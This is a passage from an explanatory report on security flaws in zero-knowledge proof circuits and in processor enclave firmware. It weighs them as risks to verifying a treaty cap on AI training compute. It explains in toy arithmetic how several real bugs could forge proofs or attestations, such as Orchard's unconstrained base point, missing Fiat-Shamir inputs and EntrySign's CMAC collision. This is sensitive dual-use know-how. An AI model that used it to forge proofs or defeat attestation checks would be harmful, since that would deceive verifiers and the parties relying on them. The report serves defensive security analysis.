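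The survey is a useful baseline for 2024, but it doesn't measure how often developers make each kind of mistake. It counts only reported bugs, mainly critical and high-impact findings from audits, and many of the reports included no working exploit. Nethermind's *ZK Circuit Security* (2025) attributes about 96% of documented bugs in SNARK systems to underconstrained circuits. That matches the survey's count of 95 out of 99 circuit bugs, but those 95 are only 67% of all 141 vulnerabilities in the survey.

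Kolozyan and colleagues adopted the survey's categories in 2026 and enlarged its set of Circom bugs from 29 to 70. They also mention a flaw in the Orchard part of the cryptocurrency Zcash that could have enabled counterfeiting and stayed hidden for years. Having few known bugs is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is sound.

### Circuits that reject honest runs

An overconstrained circuit has the opposite fault, since its equations exclude values that the intended computation can produce. In the three-bit version of the modulo-97 circuit, for example, an honest prover with x equal to 3 cannot show that x is at most 15, because the difference, 12, does not fit into three bits. Nethermind describes a circuit that should prove that one number is the square of another but also requires the root to fit into 32 bits, so it rejects every larger root even when the square is correct.

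A circuit for the compute cap could be too strict in a less obvious way, by having room for too few records. Suppose it can hold 2³⁴ records, or about 17 billion. Ten billion full records would reach the cap, so full records alone would fit. But if each chip also issued a partial record at the end of every job, a compliant run of many short jobs could produce more records than the circuit can hold, leaving the state with no way to prove its compliance.

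The survey found only one overconstrained circuit, but developers probably write them more often than that suggests, because an honest run that fails is hard to ignore and many of these mistakes are likely to be found before an audit. Testing on valid inputs is a good way to find them if the testers think of unusual but lawful cases, such as a run with an enormous number of short jobs.

The repair depends on where the mistake lies. Chaliasos and colleagues note that developers can often correct an error in the witness generator without changing the circuit or its keys. An inspected state could do this on its own, because the verifier's equations would stay the same. An overconstrained circuit needs new equations and a new verifying key, which both states would have to review. This repair loosens or removes a constraint, so the inspecting state would have reason to check that it doesn't go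 too far and leave the circuit underconstrained.

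## Which bugs have been found in deployed proof systems, and were they exploited?

Reviewers have found serious bugs in proof systems that protected large sums of money, usually with no known theft. The best-documented recent case is Orchard, a part of the cryptocurrency Zcash in which a missing constraint went unnoticed for four years. In at least two other services, whose developers had not finished setting up their keys, attackers exploited the flaw before reviewers found it. All of these systems come from cryptocurrency, but a thief and a state that has broken a compute cap both want a valid proof of a false statement.

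### How Orchard stops people spending a coin twice

Zcash lets users hide the sender, recipient and amount of a payment. Hidden coins are held in "shielded pools". One of these pools, Orchard, opened on 31 May 2022 and was the newest until July 2026. To spend a coin from Orchard, the user makes a zero-knowledge proof that the payment follows the rules, and computers on the network verify the proof.

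A payment doesn't reveal which coin it uses, so the network needs another way to detect when somebody spends the same coin twice. BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) explains that the spender publishes a nullifier, a number computed from the coin and a secret key, and the network rejects any nullifier that has appeared before. This only works if each coin has exactly one possible nullifier.

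Three relations in the circuit are supposed to guarantee that. In slightly simplified form, they are

v = Commit(a, k)

A = [v]G

nullifier = F(k, coin)

Here k is the secret key for nullifiers, a is a key for authorising payments, and v is a viewing key, which lets a wallet recognise incoming money. Commit is a function that ties v to one pair of keys. A and G are points on an elliptic curve that belong to the recipient's address, to which the coin is locked. Because A and G are fixed, only one v satisfies the second relation. Only one k is possible for that v, and that k gives only one nullifier.

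### The missing constraint

An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. The expression [v]G means v copies of the point G added together. Since v is enormous, the circuit uses a shortcut called double-and-add. To get 13 copies of G, for example, it goes from G to 3G, 6G and 13G, doubling at each step and adding another G when the next digit of 13 in binary (1101) is a 1.

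Each step uses its own copy of the base point G, and the prover fills in these copies as part of the witness. According to the official security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), one constraint required all the copies in the main loop to equal each other, but none required them to equal the real G. So the prover could choose any point, as long as it used the same one throughout the loop.

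The programmers had written the copies with the function `assign_advice`, which supplies a value without constraining it, much like Circom's `<--`. They needed `copy_advice`, which also requires the value to match an existing one. The fix uses `copy_advice` for the first copy, and the old constraint then forces all the others to match it.

The fault was in the point that went into the loop's addition formula. The loop uses what cryptographers call incomplete addition, a formula that takes less computation but fails in rare special cases, and the advisory considers this safe in principle. Blockstream (2026), a company that builds Bitcoin products, describes the faulty step as an "incomplete" rule for adding points, which could wrongly suggest that the formula was at fault.

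### From a free base point to a second payment

Ordinary multiplication modulo 97 can stand in for the elliptic curve. Suppose a coin's address has G = 5 and A = 35. The owner's true viewing key is v = 7, because 7 × 5 = 35.

To get a second nullifier for this coin, a dishonest owner has to use a different k. The circuit still computes v correctly from the new k, which gives a different viewing key, say 11. This should fail, because 11 × 5 = 55 and the address contains 35. But if the base point is free, the owner can replace 5 with 12. The circuit accepts this because 11 × 12 = 132, which is 35 modulo 97.

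With another k, the viewing key might be 13 and the false base point 40, since 13 × 40 is also 35 modulo 97. Each new k gives a nullifier that the network has not recorded, so the owner can keep spending the same coin.

This is just as feasible on a real elliptic curve, because finding the base point is easy when the multiplier is known. Much of modern cryptography depends on a different problem, finding an unknown multiplier, which is extremely hard. The developers' account, *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, adds that the real circuit used the free point for only part of the multiplication, so the result mixed the true and false points. This makes the equation a little longer but no harder to solve.

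The bug also allowed theft. The authorisation key a also goes into v, so a thief could substitute their own key and sign for somebody else's coin. The thief would need the coin's private details, which OSV says they could get from the owner's viewing key. Keeping spending keys on a separate hardware device would not have protected users if a thief had broken into the wallet software on their computer.

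### Four years of expert review

Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) say in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that the bug had escaped years of scrutiny by many of the world's best cryptographers. Ordinary use could not have revealed it, because an honest wallet always fills in the true base point. The constraint between the copies may also have misled reviewers, because anyone checking whether the base point was constrained would have found an equation that contained it in every row.

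Shielded Labs, a Swiss non-profit that supports Zcash, hired the security researcher Taylor Hornby in April 2026 to look for flaws in the protocol. Crypto Valley Journal's *Zcash Orchard fix closes double-spending vulnerability* (2026) reports that Hornby was hired part-time for three months because of a rise in security findings. In March, for instance, another researcher had used AI to find a critical flaw in Zcash's node software that was about six years old.

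Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Hornby used it in a targeted review of the Orchard circuit, found the bug the next day, and reported it at 11:53 that night. With the model's help, he also wrote an exploit that created unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network.

BlockSec reports that earlier audits of the same circuit with older AI models had missed the bug. It concludes that people and AI work best together, since Hornby designed the auditing framework and the model checked individual constraints. This is plausible, but nobody ran a controlled comparison. Hornby knew Zcash well, had built his own tools and had chosen this circuit for close review, so it's hard to say how much the new model contributed.

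### When the repair happened

Published dates for the repair range from 1 to 3 June because the response had two steps and the sources use different time zones. The developers first froze Orchard, because releasing the corrected code immediately would have shown attackers where the bug was. OSV puts the freeze at about 21:30 US Mountain Time on 1 June, which was 03:30 UTC on 2 June. Crypto Valley Journal gives 02:00 UTC, but that matches the planned time of a first attempt that failed.

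The corrected circuit took effect at 00:05 US Eastern Time on 3 June. It was still 2 June in Mountain Time, which is probably why Wilcox and colleagues say the response finished that day. They date the emergency fix to 1 June, by which they must mean the freeze, after which nobody could use the bug.

### How "unlimited" counterfeiting fits with a limited supply

Wilcox and colleagues write that an attacker could have created "an unlimited amount of counterfeit ZEC within Orchard" (ZEC is Zcash's currency). According to OSV, unlimited inflation of the total supply was impossible. Both statements are right, because the first is about coins inside the Orchard pool and the second is about Zcash as a whole.

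Amounts are hidden inside the pool, but Zcash publishes the amount whenever money enters or leaves. ZODL's *What is the turnstile in Zcash?* explains the rule that the network enforces at this boundary, known as the turnstile: no more ZEC can leave a pool than has entered it. (ZODL, the Zcash Open Development Lab, is the company that led the repair.)

Suppose users have put 4 million ZEC into the pool and an attacker adds 10 million counterfeit ZEC. The wallets in the pool now hold 14 million, but only 4 million can ever be withdrawn. If the attacker withdraws 1 million, the total supply of ZEC stays the same, but the honest users are 1 million short. They may not find out until the last of them try to withdraw.

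So the turnstile limited the damage, but only to a very high amount. Bitquery, a blockchain analytics company, estimates that an attacker could have taken roughly the contents of the pool. According to Galaxy Research, Orchard held about 3.66 million ZEC, worth some US$1.7 billion, when Zcash closed it to new deposits on 28 July.

### Did anyone exploit the Orchard bug?

No evidence of exploitation has emerged, but a double-spend would have left almost none. A false nullifier looks exactly like an honest one, and the zero-knowledge proof hides the false base point along with the rest of the witness. OSV says that analysts can look for suspicious patterns of transactions, such as coins that multiply and then come back together, but that ordinary private payments vary too much for these patterns to show whether a double-spend occurred.

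Wilcox and colleagues consider exploitation unlikely. They argue that very few people could have found a bug that so many experts had missed, that Hornby is exceptionally skilled and had the newest tools, and that the developers fixed the bug within days of his discovery. The first argument is the strongest. The quick fix reduced the chance of exploitation only after Hornby found the bug, not during the four years before. Wilcox and colleagues themselves tell users not to rely on their assessment.

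The developers also point out that the turnstile detected no excess withdrawals. This rules out withdrawals totaling more than the pool officially held, but BlockSec notes that small withdrawals over a long period would not have triggered the limit. CryptoRank reports that Wei Dai replied similarly to people who thought a major theft would have produced obvious withdrawals. Dai argued that a sophisticated attacker would avoid draining the pool and could spread counterfeit coins gradually through private payments. Such an attacker might also have made money by betting that the price of ZEC would fall.

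Blockstream accepts that the best evidence suggests no one exploited the bug, but adds that this "is not the same as proof". Blockstream has a commercial interest in the argument, since it uses the case to recommend Bitcoin and its own network, Liquid. But it concedes that a bug in Liquid's code could also allow undetectable inflation, and says only that Liquid's simpler design makes this less likely.

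Emptying the Orchard pool may provide some evidence of whether anyone used the flaw. Zcash now lets coins leave Orchard but not enter it, and has opened a replacement, Ironwood, whose circuit its developers have formally verified. If honest users cannot all withdraw their coins, somebody must have made counterfeits. Galaxy Research, which may itself hold investments in ZEC, says that emptying Orchard without a shortfall would prove that nobody had used the flaw. This is a slight overstatement, because some users have probably lost their keys, and counterfeits could take the place of coins that their owners never withdraw.

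CoinGape's *Zcash Urges $300M ZEC Migration From Sapling Over Security Fears* (2026) reports that Ironwood held about 85% of all shielded ZEC by late November. Most of the money has therefore moved, but a shortfall would show up only in the last withdrawals.

The price of ZEC fell on the mere possibility of counterfeits. Blockstream says it dropped by about 60% in just over 24 hours, from $629 to a low of $254, while Bloomberg puts the fall at about 50%. In a treaty, the inspecting state would have similar doubts about every "pass" it had accepted before the repair. The old proofs would still be valid under the old verifying key, and the state could not tell from them which verdicts were false.

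### Other flaws that came to light before any known theft

ZODL's chief executive, Josh Swihart, said the Orchard flaw was in "the handwritten rules, not in the underlying cryptography", according to Bitcoinist's *Zcash Bug Could Have Minted Unlimited ZEC Undetected* (2026). An earlier Zcash bug was in the cryptography. In March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer who worked for the Zcash Company, found that the published method Zcash used to generate its public keys released values that provers didn't need. A cheat could use them to turn a valid proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another.

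The company told almost nobody about the flaw at first. It removed the flaw in October 2018 as part of a planned upgrade to a different proof system, and announced both the flaw and the fix in February 2019. It found no evidence of counterfeiting but, as with Orchard, could not rule it out. The mistake was in the scientific paper itself, so comparing the code with the paper line by line would not have revealed it.

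Tornado Cash, the mixing service whose hash circuit lacked a constraint, is unusual because its own developers exploited the bug. The flaw let anyone claim a deposit that did not exist and withdraw other people's money. In October 2019 the developers withdrew the deposits before a thief could, replaced the circuit, and made the money available to its owners again. They announced this under the title *Tornado.cash got hacked. By us.* They could rescue the money only because they, like any other user, could make proofs for the service.

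In 2025, Solana, a large blockchain, had a different problem in its ZK ElGamal Proof program, which checks proofs about encrypted token balances. Many proof systems protect the verifier with a random challenge that the prover cannot predict. The Fiat–Shamir transformation avoids a live exchange of messages by having the prover compute the challenge as a hash of the values it has already chosen. This is secure only if the hash covers every value that the prover must fix in advance.

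A small example modulo 97 shows why. Suppose that the prover chooses u and v, the challenge is c, and the verifier accepts a false statement only if

u + c × v = 50 (mod 97).

If the prover has to fix u = 29 and v = 3 first, the equation holds for only one challenge in 97, c = 7. Real systems have so many possible challenges that the chance of a false proof passing is negligible. But if the developer forgets to include u in the hash, the prover can compute c first and then choose a u that makes the equation true for that c, so the false proof always passes.

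Solana's program left out values in this way. The flaw could have let an attacker create tokens or take them from other accounts, but only tokens that used the confidential-transfer feature. The developers received the report in April 2025 and privately sent a fix to the network's operators within days. They knew of no exploitation. In June, researchers reported a second, similar flaw, and Solana turned the program off for further review.

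### Flaws that attackers used

The clearest thefts came from a much simpler mistake than Orchard's. Veil Cash and Foom Cash, two private payment services, used Groth16, a popular proof system with very short proofs. Groth16 needs a separate set-up for each circuit, in which the participants generate random secrets, use them to compute the public keys, and then destroy the secrets. Two values in the verifying key are identical placeholders until the final stage, when the last contribution is supposed to make one of them random.

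The developers of both services skipped this stage and deployed their verifiers with the placeholders unchanged. Because the two placeholder values are equal, the verifier's equation no longer separates the public statement from the private part of the proof, and a prover can satisfy it without a valid witness. Attackers withdrew money from both services that they had never deposited.

A perfect circuit would not have prevented either theft, but comparing two values in the public verifying key would have revealed the mistake at once. Attackers may have found this flaw first partly because anyone who looked at the key could see it, whereas finding the Orchard bug required a detailed understanding of the circuit.

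If a treaty used Groth16, the inspecting state could not derive the verifying key from the agreed circuit alone, because the key would also depend on the random secrets used in the set-up. Anyone who knew those secrets could forge proofs. Both states would therefore have to take part in the set-up. The result is secure as long as at least one participant destroys its share of the secrets, so a state that destroyed its own share would not need to trust the other.

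Aztec Connect, a discontinued service for private transactions on Ethereum, also lost funds in 2026. The loss alone is not evidence of a circuit bug, because services like this also need contracts that hold the money and act on the result of each proof. Chaliasos and colleagues' survey found 13 vulnerabilities in this type of connecting code. The loss would count as a circuit exploit only if an investigation traced it to the circuit's constraints.

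Known thefts are a poor measure of how many flaws attackers have found. Anyone can see that a public contract has been emptied, but an attack on a private pool may leave no trace. Cryptocurrency thieves also have a reason to reveal themselves eventually, because they usually want to convert their gains into ordinary money. A state that could forge compliance verdicts would have no such reason, and could keep using the flaw in secret.

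### Does a zkVM remove the risk?

A zkVM leaves the constraints to the programmers who model the processor, and they have made the same kind of mistake as Orchard's.

RISC Zero's zkVM was missing a constraint in versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2. Many processor instructions read two registers (small storage slots for numbers) and write the result to a third. The missing constraint let a dishonest prover make the machine treat the first register as if it held the same value as the second. RISC Zero fixed this in version 2.1.0.

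This kind of confusion could badly affect a compliance program. Suppose the program subtracts the cap from the total and outputs "pass" if the result is zero or less. If a prover can make the processor subtract the cap from itself, the result is always zero, and every run passes.

The security firm OtterSec has broken six zkVMs using a different type of flaw, similar to Solana's. The systems left some necessary values out of the hash that produced the challenge, so a prover could adjust those values afterwards and obtain a valid proof of a false result. This attack would work even if the processor circuit had no bugs. Many separate teams made a similar mistake, which also weakens the case for using two zkVMs as independent checks on each other.

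Verifiers can be faulty too. In January 2025, the companies LambdaClass, 3Mi Labs and Aligned disclosed flaws in SP1 that a dishonest prover could combine to prove false statements. Part of the problem was in how SP1 checks one proof inside another, which it does to compress a long computation into a single short proof. SP1 had another verifier flaw in 2026, despite repairs to the first set and continued audits.

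Libraries have to be correct too. OpenVM, another zkVM, had a flaw (CVE-2026-46669) in its library for pairings, operations on elliptic curves that some signature schemes and proof systems use. A compliance program that checked chip signatures with a faulty library could accept false records even if the modelled processor executed every instruction correctly.

A zkVM has advantages over a circuit written for one treaty. Many companies use the same zkVM, so more people have a reason to test it, and a repair helps every company that uses it. But Orchard also had expert designers, a lot of money at stake and years of use. A zkVM is also far more complicated than a circuit that adds up records and compares the total with a cap. For a rule that simple, two states might reasonably prefer a small circuit that their own experts could check in full, especially if they could keep the signature checks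 simple. As the rule becomes more complicated, writing its constraints by hand becomes riskier and the case for a zkVM gets stronger.

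## What flaws have been found in enclave firmware?

An enclave runs the compliance-checking program as ordinary machine code, so a developer can't forget a constraint, as can happen with a zero-knowledge proof. But the verdict depends on the enclave's firmware, where researchers have found flaws that would let the machine's owner read the records, change the result or forge the attestation. Almost all of this research concerns cloud computing, where customers want protection from the company that runs the server. Under a treaty, the inspected state would probably run the server.

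### The layers under a verdict

The newer enclaves from Intel and AMD, TDX and SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The server's owner controls the hypervisor, the program that manages all the virtual machines on the server. TDX and SEV-SNP have to keep the hypervisor out of the protected machine while still letting it manage that machine. The table lists the code that a verdict depends on, starting with the code closest to the hardware.

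| Layer | What it does | What a flaw could let the owner do |
|---|---|---|
| Microcode | Controls how the main processor carries out instructions | Change the program's arithmetic while its hash stays the same |
| Security-processor firmware | Starts the chip securely and, on AMD chips, signs attestations | Sign an attestation for a program that never ran |
| Module that manages protected machines | Keeps the hypervisor out of their memory | Read the records or alter the running total |
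| GPU firmware | Extends the protection to an AI chip | Read or alter what the AI chip computes |
| Attestation checking | Tests signatures, hashes and version numbers for the inspecting state | Pass off an unsafe enclave as a safe one |
| The program's interface to the host | Brings records in and sends the verdict out | Feed in data that the program mishandles |

The layers' arrangement varies by chip. AMD's security processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, also runs the firmware that manages protected machines. Intel's TDX module does this job on the main processor, in a special mode.

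Many of the flaws below require administrator rights on the server. That makes them less alarming for a cloud customer who trusts the provider's staff, but an inspected state that owned the server would already have those rights. It would also have physical access, which allows some attacks that don't need a bug in the code. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* describes one such attack on memory, DDRop, in which a circuit board costing under $200 makes Intel and AMD processors read old encrypted data as current.

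### Google's reviews with AMD and Intel

Google sells enclaves to its cloud customers and has reviewed the firmware together with the chip makers. For the first review, AMD gave the team its source code and production chips for testing (Forshaw 2022). The work took several months, according to Google Cloud's *Security through collaboration*. Google Project Zero (2023), the company's team of vulnerability researchers, then announced a review of the first version of Intel's TDX, using code that Intel had not yet released. Google and Intel reviewed TDX again for five months in 2025, according to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*. The results appear in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues 2026).

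| Review | Code examined | Flaws found | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, published 2022 | Security-processor firmware on third-generation EPYC server chips ("Milan") | 19 issues, from misused cryptography to memory corruption | AMD fixed them and published bulletins |
| Intel, published 2023 | TDX 1.0, before release | 10 vulnerabilities | Intel dealt with all of them before production |
| Intel, published 2026 | TDX 1.5, already in use | 5 vulnerabilities, plus lesser weaknesses | Intel sent out repaired versions from September to December 2025 |

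The totals show that expert review finds serious flaws even in code already in use. Microsoft and Intel had reviewed TDX 1.5 and found several vulnerabilities, yet Swidowski and colleagues found five more in the production version. The totals can't be used to judge whether the firmware is getting safer, because the three reviews covered different code and the last one counted lesser weaknesses separately.

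SecurityWeek reports that only two of the flaws in the 2023 review were memory-safety errors, which let code read or write outside the memory it is supposed to use. Logic errors were the most common type. A safer programming language can prevent many memory errors, but it would not have helped much with the other flaws.

The most serious flaw found in the 2025 review was a logic error in live migration, a feature that moves a running virtual machine from one server to another. The TDX module imports the machine's settings in stages and checks each one as it arrives. One setting controls debug mode, in which the hypervisor can read all of the machine's memory. A function meant for setting up new machines could change this setting after the check, and the module didn't check it again. The owner of the receiving server could therefore turn on debug mode and read the memory of a protected machine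 that had already passed attestation. Intel's fix blocks that function once an import has started.

Swidowski and colleagues advise customers who do not yet have the repair to confirm from the attestation that migration is off. An inspecting state could insist on this permanently, because a compliance check does not need to move between servers while it runs. But turning off migration for one virtual machine does not remove the migration code. TDX 1.5 has 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0, and a hypervisor could reach another of the five flaws, which leaked the module's own memory, through a virtual machine it had created itself.

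Since these reviews, AMD (2026) has listed several more flaws in SEV firmware that a malicious hypervisor could exploit. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported a new group of TDX vulnerabilities that could let a server's owner bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory.

### AMD's microcode signatures

Manufacturers can fix some processor errors with microcode patches, which the processor should accept only if the manufacturer has signed them. In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD that they could make their own patches that AMD's processors would accept, a flaw known as EntrySign or CVE-2024-56161.

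The mistake was in how the processor computed a fingerprint of each patch. A signature covers this short fingerprint, so the signature is secure only if nobody can find a second patch with the same fingerprint. Cryptographic hash functions have this property, but AMD used CMAC, which is designed to let two parties who share a secret key detect changes to their messages. CMAC doesn't prevent someone who knows the key from finding a second patch with the same fingerprint.

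A small example modulo 97 shows the problem. Suppose a patch consists of two numbers, x and y, and its fingerprint is

5x + 7y (mod 97),

where 5 and 7 are the secret key. The genuine patch, x = 10 and y = 20, has the fingerprint 190, which is 93 modulo 97. An attacker wants x to be 30 instead. Anyone who knows the key can work out that y must then be 75, because 150 + 525 = 675, which is also 93. The old signature now fits the new patch. CMAC uses encryption instead of multiplication, but someone with the key can calculate a correction there too.

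Every processor had to contain the key to check patches, so it was unlikely to stay secret forever. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's finding that AMD had used an example key already published in a document from the US standards agency NIST, from the first generation of its Zen processors until at least the fourth. Google's researchers used the key to forge both patches and the public keys that were supposed to authenticate them.

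As a demonstration, they published a patch that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. They also made it mark each result as invalid so that correctly written software would ignore it, a safeguard that a real attacker would leave out. If an inspected state could change what a comparison instruction did, the agreed program could wrongly treat 1.2 × 10²⁵ as below the cap of 10²⁵. The attested hash would still be correct because the program would be unchanged. In its bulletin, AMD accepts that malicious microcode could compromise both the confidentiality and the integrity of a protected machine.

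The fix replaced CMAC with a secure hash function and updated the security processor so that the new check is in place before the main processor can load a tampered patch. AMD sent the fix to its customers on 17 December 2024, and Google disclosed the flaw on 3 February 2025, 131 days after reporting it. During those 131 days, an inspecting state outside the small group that knew about the flaw would have had no reason to doubt an AMD attestation. In April, AMD added its fifth-generation Zen processors to the list of affected products.

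### Flaws disclosed in 2026

In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed StackWarp, a hardware flaw that affects all five generations of Zen processors. A program stores temporary values and the addresses it must return to in a region of memory called the stack, and it keeps track of its current position there. StackWarp lets the hypervisor shift this position inside a protected machine, which can make the program use the wrong values or run the wrong code.

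AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates this flaw as low in severity, scoring it 3.2 out of 10 on one of the two scales it uses. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the flaw undermines SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees on systems that leave simultaneous multithreading (which lets two tasks share a processor core) turned on. For a compliance check, that conclusion matters more than the score, because the score combines several kinds of harm, while the owner needs only to change the program's result to get a false pass.

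Other flaws leak data, including one described in *SKYFALL* that lets privileged software recover data from inside a protected machine through traces in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. The inspected state already controls the server, so this would expose its secrets only to itself. But the protected machine may also hold the key that signs its verdict, and a state that obtained the key could sign a "pass" without running the program.

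Researchers at ETH Zurich found two flaws that let a server's owner forge the attestation. Both involve the Infinity Fabric, the connections that carry data between parts of an AMD processor. When the server starts, the security processor must set up a table of which virtual machine owns each part of memory, which SEV-SNP uses to keep the hypervisor out. The first flaw, Fabricked, became public in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that it misdirects data during start-up and worked every time in the researchers' tests. The owner can then read and change the memory of a virtual machine that appears to be protected.

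*Mior* (2026) describes a second way to corrupt the same connections. The security processor passes its start-up checks, but its settings go to a device the attacker controls, so the memory protection never turns on. An attacker can exploit both flaws with software alone. According to The Hacker News, AMD lists SEV firmware dated August 2026 as a fix for Mior, but planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December, after the attack became public in November.

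### The interface between the program and the host

Even a perfect enclave has to take in data from outside. Suppose the compliance program gets the number of chip records from the host, and the host reports eight billion when there are twelve billion. If the program stops reading after eight billion, a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations appears to be 0.8 × 10²⁵. A commitment that fixes the number of records would prevent this, but only if the program checks it.

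*A Tale of Two Worlds* (Van Bulck et al., 2019) looked for less obvious mistakes of this kind in eight open-source frameworks that are supposed to check whatever crosses an enclave's boundary, and found 35 flaws. For example, a host might give the enclave program an output address inside the enclave's own memory, so that the program overwrites its own data. The researchers used some of the flaws to extract secret keys. Most of the frameworks were for SGX, Intel's older type of enclave, which protects a single program.

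With TDX and SEV-SNP, developers can now run a standard operating system inside the protected machine, so they don't have to design every exchange with the host. But the operating system's drivers then handle data from a host that may be hostile, and programmers wrote many of those drivers assuming the host was honest. The 2025 review of TDX did not cover drivers or similar code. An operating system also adds far more code than a program for adding up records would need, so two states might do better with a very small operating system, or none.

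In April 2026, Google Cloud described an AMD firmware flaw that could have let a hypervisor write into a protected virtual machine's memory through the IOMMU, the hardware that controls which parts of memory a device may use. The hypervisor could have changed the data of a program inside the machine even if the program checked all of its inputs correctly.

### Nvidia's GPU enclaves

A program that only adds up chip records doesn't need a GPU, so a treaty could have it run without GPU firmware. The firmware would matter if the check had to run an AI model, such as a classifier that screens another model's outputs, or if the records came from the GPU's own counters.

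*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains how an Nvidia GPU identifies itself. Each GPU contains a permanent secret and combines it with measurements of its firmware to produce a signing key, so different firmware should produce a different key. Its attestation also identifies the versions of its firmware and driver.

According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a verifier on an Intel server has to check both the main processor's TDX attestation and the GPU's attestation, and the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the checks succeed. The protected virtual machine uses the same keys. If a flaw in TDX or SEV-SNP lets the owner read that machine's memory, the owner can probably get the keys too, even if the GPU's firmware has no bugs.

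Published research describes many more specific flaws in AMD's and Intel's enclaves than in Nvidia's GPU firmware. This is only weak evidence that the GPUs are safer, because they have offered enclaves for a much shorter time and outside researchers have had less opportunity to study their closed firmware.

### How a fix changes the attestation

An attestation identifies a program and the versions of the firmware it runs on. When a manufacturer fixes a serious flaw in the firmware, it raises a number called the security version. The inspecting state can then reject any attestation whose security version is below a minimum.

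The minimum acceptable version depends on the chip. After the microcode repair, AMD's bulletin gave 24 as the fixed SEV-SNP version for Milan chips and 23 for the next generation, Genoa, so version 23 is acceptable on a Genoa chip but out of date on a Milan chip. AMD does not always use version numbers to identify a repair. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* tells customers to look for a separate marker in the attestation that shows whether a server has the repair. An inspecting state whose code checked only version numbers could miss this marker.

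The version number would be worthless if old firmware could simply claim to be new. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how AMD tries to prevent this by tying the signing key to the version. In slightly simplified form, each chip has a permanent root secret, s₂₅₅, and computes a chain of further secrets by hashing:

s₂₅₄ = H(s₂₅₅), s₂₅₃ = H(s₂₅₄), and so on down to s₀.

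Firmware with security version 24 receives s₂₄ and uses it to derive its signing key. It can also compute s₂₃ by hashing s₂₄, but version 23 cannot compute s₂₄ because nobody knows a practical way to reverse the hash function. A valid signature from the version 24 key should therefore mean that the chip was running version 24 or later.

This only works if the root secret never leaves the protected start-up code. Shen and Qin extracted it from Milan chips using software alone. AMD had protected the chips' fuses, tiny components that store permanent data, against reading but not properly against writing. Part of the attack relied on an older flaw that AMD had mentioned in a 2021 bulletin without technical details. With the root secret, an owner can compute the key for every version, including those AMD has not yet released, and attach a valid signature to any statement.

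Installing the latest firmware does not solve this problem, because an attacker can forge attestations for that version too. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Unless AMD can replace the secret on Milan chips in a way that verifiers can recognise, an inspecting state would have good reason to stop accepting those chips.

Intel's TCB recovery process updates the information that verifiers use, so that old firmware no longer counts as fully secure. Intel began sending out fixes for the five flaws in TDX 1.5 in September 2025, but planned to start TCB recovery after publicly disclosing the flaws on 10 February 2026. During those months, an inspecting state that relied on Intel's status information could have accepted vulnerable firmware as up to date.

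### What earlier attestations are worth

Attestations made before a firmware fix raise the same doubt as proofs made before a circuit was repaired. If an inspected state submitted a "pass" from a Milan server in November 2024, before AMD sent out its microcode fix, the signature is still valid, but the attestation doesn't show whether the server's owner had loaded false microcode.

If a flaw lets an owner obtain signing keys, the owner can forge backdated attestations long after the supposed run. The date on which the inspecting state received an attestation can sometimes help rule this out. If the state received it before the flaw became public, it can't have been forged after that. It could still be false, because somebody may have found the flaw earlier and kept it secret.

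A better remedy is to run the check again. The inspected state would load the same program onto a repaired server, supply the records it had committed to before the original check, and obtain a new attestation. If the new verdict is also "pass", the inspecting state no longer has to rely on the old one. This works only if the inspected state keeps its records, perhaps for years, and the original commitment doesn't depend on the faulty enclave. A treaty could require both, and could set a deadline for repeating checks after a repair. Without a deadline, an honest state waiting for a server maker's update might appear to be stalling.

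### Comparison with circuits

Two states may not be able to get the code for enclave firmware. They could read every constraint in a small zero-knowledge circuit, although experts read Zcash's Orchard circuit for years and missed a bug. IT-Online reports that AMD has published the source code for its SEV technology, but according to Shen and Qin, AMD publishes nothing about how the chip protects the root secret. Swidowski and colleagues had Intel's cooperation but could not review MCHECK, the part of Intel's microcode that checks how the server is set up, because they did not have its source code. A rival state would probably get less access than Google did in that review, and a proof about the published firmware would not cover the unpublished parts.

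The states could also repair a circuit themselves, but only the chip maker is supposed to be able to sign new microcode, and several companies may have to pass it on. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) says that fully fixing the microcode flaw requires an update from the server's manufacturer, not just an operating-system update. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-56161* describes Red Hat as mostly a "release vehicle" for such code, with little or no insight into what it contains. A state that depended on a foreign chip maker could therefore be unable to repair its own compliance system.

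Past abuse of an enclave can be as hard to detect as a double-spend in Orchard, because a forged attestation has the same valid signature as a genuine one. Google has said several times that it found no evidence that anyone had exploited these flaws against its cloud customers. Those statements are useful to customers because Google runs the servers and can search its own records for intruders. Under a treaty, the inspected state would hold the server's records. False microcode also disappears when the server restarts, so an inspector who arrived the next day might find nothing wrong with the machine.

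## How many bugs do testing tools and AI auditors find?

States may be unable to detect past abuse of a faulty circuit or enclave, so they need to find as many flaws as possible before they rely on the code. Automated tools help, but they miss most known circuit bugs. In July 2026, Kolozyan and colleagues published a test of six tools on real bugs in Circom circuits. Together, the tools found just under half of the bugs when given the faulty code on its own, and about a fifth when they had to search whole projects.

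### Three ways to search a circuit

A bug that *zkFuzz* reports in a Circom library called circom-monolith shows how the main methods differ. The circuit should halve a number x and round down. The witness generator computes the half, y, and the remainder, b, and the circuit has two equations:

b = x − 2y

b(1 − b) = 0

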